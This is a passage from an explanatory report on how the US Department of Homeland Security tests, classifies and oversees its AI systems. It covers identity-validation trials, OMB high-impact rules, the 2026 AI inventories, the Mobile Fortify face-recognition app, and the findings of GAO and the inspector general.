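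In the 2024 results, only 10 of the 16 vendors in the selfie-matching track performed acceptably on every measure. These vendors had chosen to take part, so the market as a whole may perform worse. Checking ID documents proved a major challenge, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*. The Directorate did not publish the full results for that track, so an agency buying this software cannot tell from the public record how often it fails.

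A year-long successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), covered the same three problems in turn and had reached spoof detection by its third phase, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) reports that, for the document track, testers photograph genuine and counterfeit IDs with smartphones and measure the error rates independently of the vendors. If they used only counterfeits, software that rejected every document would get a perfect score.

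*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Directorate extended the rally to AI-generated IDs and deepfakes in September 2026. According to a summary of the announcement by the news site Newsroom America, the Directorate opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. A counterfeit license stays useful as test material for years, but software that catches all of this year's deepfakes may miss next year's. The testers will therefore need a steady supply of new deepfakes, which data sharing could help provide.

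Error rates in remote checks can also differ between demographic groups, and these differences may be harder to find than at an airport. TSA can install the same camera and lights at every checkpoint, but people at home use whatever phone and lighting they have. If people in one group tend to own older phones, the software may reject them more often even if it handles every skin tone equally well. To detect this, testers would have to vary the phones and lighting as well as the volunteers, and they would need many more trials to separate the causes.

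## Do test results decide whether DHS uses an AI system?

Test results alone rarely decide whether DHS uses an AI system. Federal rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, but they set no passing score. They also let the component that wants the system run the test and accept the risk. Much therefore depends on the earlier decision about whether the use counts as high-impact.

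The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. Its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10 required extra safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including an impact assessment, real-world testing and an independent evaluation, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum keeps most of the safeguards and applies them to high-impact AI. It does not repeat the explicit requirement to look for differences in performance between demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Agencies still have to describe how they will prevent unlawful discrimination, but they can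 do so without the kind of test the Directorate runs at the Maryland Test Facility.

### From proposal to deployment

Suppose ICE wants to buy software that predicts which people will go into hiding while their immigration cases are pending. ICE and the chief AI officer must first decide whether the use is high-impact. OMB presumes that it is, because its list of presumed high-impact uses includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, as well as face recognition, vehicle tracking and social media monitoring. An official can still determine that the software is not high-impact on the grounds that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. The official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the determination at any time.

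If the use is high-impact, ICE must test the software before deploying it, and the test must reflect the results ICE expects in the real world. OMB does not require an outside tester, but a score from the vendor's sales material would not meet its description of the test. If the vendor keeps its model closed, ICE can enter queries and observe the outputs, or send evaluation data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. ICE can make a vendor-run test more trustworthy by choosing the cases itself and withholding the correct answers, so that the vendor cannot tune the software to them.

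ICE must also write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and its expected benefits compared with the existing process. A reviewer at the agency who did not help develop the software looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk by signing the assessment, but OMB does not require that official to resolve them. OMB wants agencies to delegate the power to accept the risk to the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the mission. The official may therefore be someone who needs the software, and can approve it even if the test shows that it is wrong about three of every four people it flags.

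None of these steps requires the Directorate. ICE could ask it to run the test or supply the independent reviewer, and Directive 026-11, if still in force, gives it a role in testing face recognition. But the Directorate cannot stop a deployment. The component, the chief AI officer and their superiors have that power.

After deployment, ICE must monitor the software, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. If a high-impact use lacks any of the minimum practices, including testing, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB also tells agencies to plan for stopping AI that does not perform at an "appropriate level", but it lets them define that level, so the agency using the system judges whether a bad test result is reason to stop.

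Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is reasonable because a pilot is often the only way to collect realistic test data. But if officers stop someone because of a pilot's output, the consequences for that person are the same as in full deployment.

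The chief AI officer must report any waiver of these practices to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. DHS's 2025 compliance plan describes a process in which the chief AI officer consults the component's senior AI official, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). DHS did not say whether it had issued any waivers.

### The inventories of 2026

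DHS published its 2025 inventory of AI uses in late January 2026. It listed 238 uses, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact, 108 that it classed as not high-impact, and 46 that were presumed to be high-impact under OMB's rules but that DHS determined were not.

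The 51 high-impact uses are about a quarter of all active uses. In December 2024, under the earlier memorandum, DHS had placed a similar share, 39 of 158 active uses, in the protected categories (DHS, 2024). The share of AI uses under extra safeguards therefore hardly changed between the two administrations, although the categories are not identical. The 46 exempted uses are a large group, and many belong to CBP and ICE.

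One exempted use is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that the tool only supplies addresses, which are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect anyone. Officers review and validate the leads before acting. DHS gave similar reasons for most of the other exempted uses.

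Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this kind of defense a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. OMB's text partly supports the objection, because a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But OMB also accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, so the dispute is about how much officers rely on the output. DHS could measure this by giving officers the same cases with and without the tool's addresses and counting how often their choices changed. Without such evidence, DHS is exempting tools from testing based on an untested assumption about how much its officers rely on them.

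Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop them. The deadline changed what some agencies did. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some of their high-impact uses as not high-impact. DHS had published no update by the deadline. It had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

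DHS published its updated inventory in July, with more than 50 high-impact uses and most of the information on safeguards filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July to the uses that had previously lacked this information. DHS may have met the deadline and published late, or it may have kept running systems it should have stopped. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

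Several uses changed category in the update:

| Use | Change | Reason DHS gave |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | From high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, a visa database | From high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | It is a search function and not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | From deployed back to pilot | None |
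| TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Upgraded to high-impact | None |

CBP also deleted what it had written about the identity tool's safeguards. The downgrade may be correct, but OMB requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each downgrade, as far as law and policy allow. Officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the component that decides immigration applications, use the visa database with face recognition to detect fraud. DHS did give a reason for that downgrade, and a critic could challenge it by asking how often an officer refuses an application mainly because of a face match.

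ICE's license plate reader had been operational since September 2025, but ICE returned it to pilot status. At the same time, ICE removed the entries on the tool's safeguards, all of which had been marked "in-progress". As a pilot, the tool no longer has to meet the minimum practices if ICE limits its scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. ICE did not explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it cut back the tool's use or only relabeled it.

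TSA's upgrade, by contrast, brought the tool under stricter rules. Answer Engine went live on June 11. DHS described the tool's safeguards but listed an appeal process as not applicable. Anex-Ries's colleague Tom Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

The update also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

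ICE retired two high-impact tools, but FedScoop reported no test result behind either decision. One tool, Hurricane Score, had been in use since February 2019. It rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade the authorities while their immigration cases were pending. The other had screened job applicants' resumes since January 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. If so, ICE stopped using it because it performed poorly, but only after seven years.

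### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP have used since May 2025 to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the data to CBP, which submits it to government matching systems and returns possible matches with names and other details. ICE told its deportation officers by email to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025).

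DHS classed the app as high-impact. In the January 2026 inventory, eight months after ICE began using the app, ICE listed its pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process were also unfinished, according to the copy of ICE's entry in DHS AI Explorer's *AI Use Case Inventory*. OMB's one-year transition period had not ended, so OMB's requirement to discontinue use did not yet apply. A DHS component could therefore use face recognition on the street before it had finished testing it.

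Responsibility for the testing is divided. ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's AI models, which CBP owns and operates. It referred readers to CBP's entry, and its own entry does not mention the Directorate. CBP uses matching software from the Japanese company NEC. A test by CBP or NEC could show how well the models match faces, but ICE would still need to know how well they work with the photographs its officers take and what the officers do with the results.

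EconoTimes reported that by June 12, DHS had updated the entry to say that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for harms to privacy and civil rights. DHS did not give an error rate or any results from that monitoring.

Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* ranks NEC's matching software among the most advanced in use, but the January 2025 test results for airport systems are weak evidence of how well the app works on the street. Airport travelers usually face a fixed camera, whereas an officer with a phone may photograph someone who is moving, turned away or standing in the dark. The app then searches many records, while a TSA checkpoint compares a traveler with one ID photo. Poor pictures make it harder to find the right person, and lowering the match threshold to compensate would return more wrong people.

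Some people whom officers photograph will also have no picture in the database, so any match for them is wrong. If officers scan 2,000 such people and the system returns a candidate for 1 percent of them, it gives officers the wrong name for 20 people. A test that measured only how often the system matched people in the database to their own photos would count none of these errors.

The Directorate could design a more suitable test. Officers could use their usual phones to photograph volunteers outdoors, by day and at night. The testers could leave some volunteers out of the gallery and add stored photographs to make it about as large as the real one. They could then measure how often the system returned the wrong person, and compare the groups.

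GAO has recommended evidence of this kind for biometrics generally. In April 2024 it reported that experts, advocates and other stakeholders were concerned about the limited understanding of how biometric systems perform and affect people, and it suggested comprehensive evaluations. Biometric Update's *US oversight body calls for more real-world biometrics testing, bias protections* summarized the report as a call for more real-world testing.

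Human review is also a weaker safeguard on the street. The ban on acting on AI output alone means an officer needs some other evidence, but ICE justified the app by saying that officers in the field "must work with limited information". An officer with little other information will find it hard to notice when the app is wrong.

### What the auditors found

In January 2025, a year before these inventories, the department's inspector general warned of weak oversight. DHS had an AI strategy but no plan for implementing it, and it relied on vendors' assessments of their own generative AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The auditors also found that the offices reviewing AI for privacy and civil rights lacked resources. EconoTimes noted that DHS's public reporting left out 66 uses listed in its internal inventory, without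 a formal justification. DHS has since completed a risk management framework for AI, which it described in its 2025 compliance plan.

GAO found a similar weakness in DHS's oversight of surveillance technology. Its *Law Enforcement* (2024) examined CBP, ICE and the Secret Service, which together used more than 20 types of technology to watch public places, including face recognition and license plate readers. DHS was developing procedures to assess AI for bias but had none that covered all of these technologies. Its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties could advise the components, but they did not have to consult it. The office was short-staffed and did not know about many of the technologies in use, according to Nextgov's *DHS surveillance tools lack bias and privacy protections, GAO says* (2024).

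GAO recommended that the civil rights office develop procedures for assessing bias and apply them to new technologies and those already in use. DHS agreed, but in June 2025 it asked GAO to close both recommendations because it had sent layoff notices to the office's employees. GAO refused, noting that the law provides for the head of that office and that the work still needed to be done. GAO still lists both recommendations as open, along with three on privacy.

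The layoffs at the civil rights office also affect AI approvals. A component needs an independent reviewer for each high-impact use, and that office was an obvious place to find one. With fewer people there, a component is more likely to choose a reviewer from its own staff, who may know the system better but has more reason to want it approved.

In February 2024, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the uses listed in its AI inventory were really AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses was not. In February 2026, GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes, but GAO did not assess whether the systems gave accurate results.

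Critics say that standard is too low or that DHS has not met it. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have failed to follow even the Trump administration's minimal transparency rules. They also argue that the inventory gives the public too little detail to judge the risks of particular systems.

DHS has said little in reply and did not answer FedScoop's questions about the January or July inventory. It has publicly defended the tools mainly by citing the governance rules that ICE described to Wilkinson and, in the inventory, faster identification and officers' review of leads. These are reasons to use the tools and evidence that procedures exist, but they do not include error rates. ICE's January entry for Mobile Fortify gave only the status of the pre-deployment test, "in-progress", and even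 an entry of "completed" would not have shown how often the app identified the wrong person.
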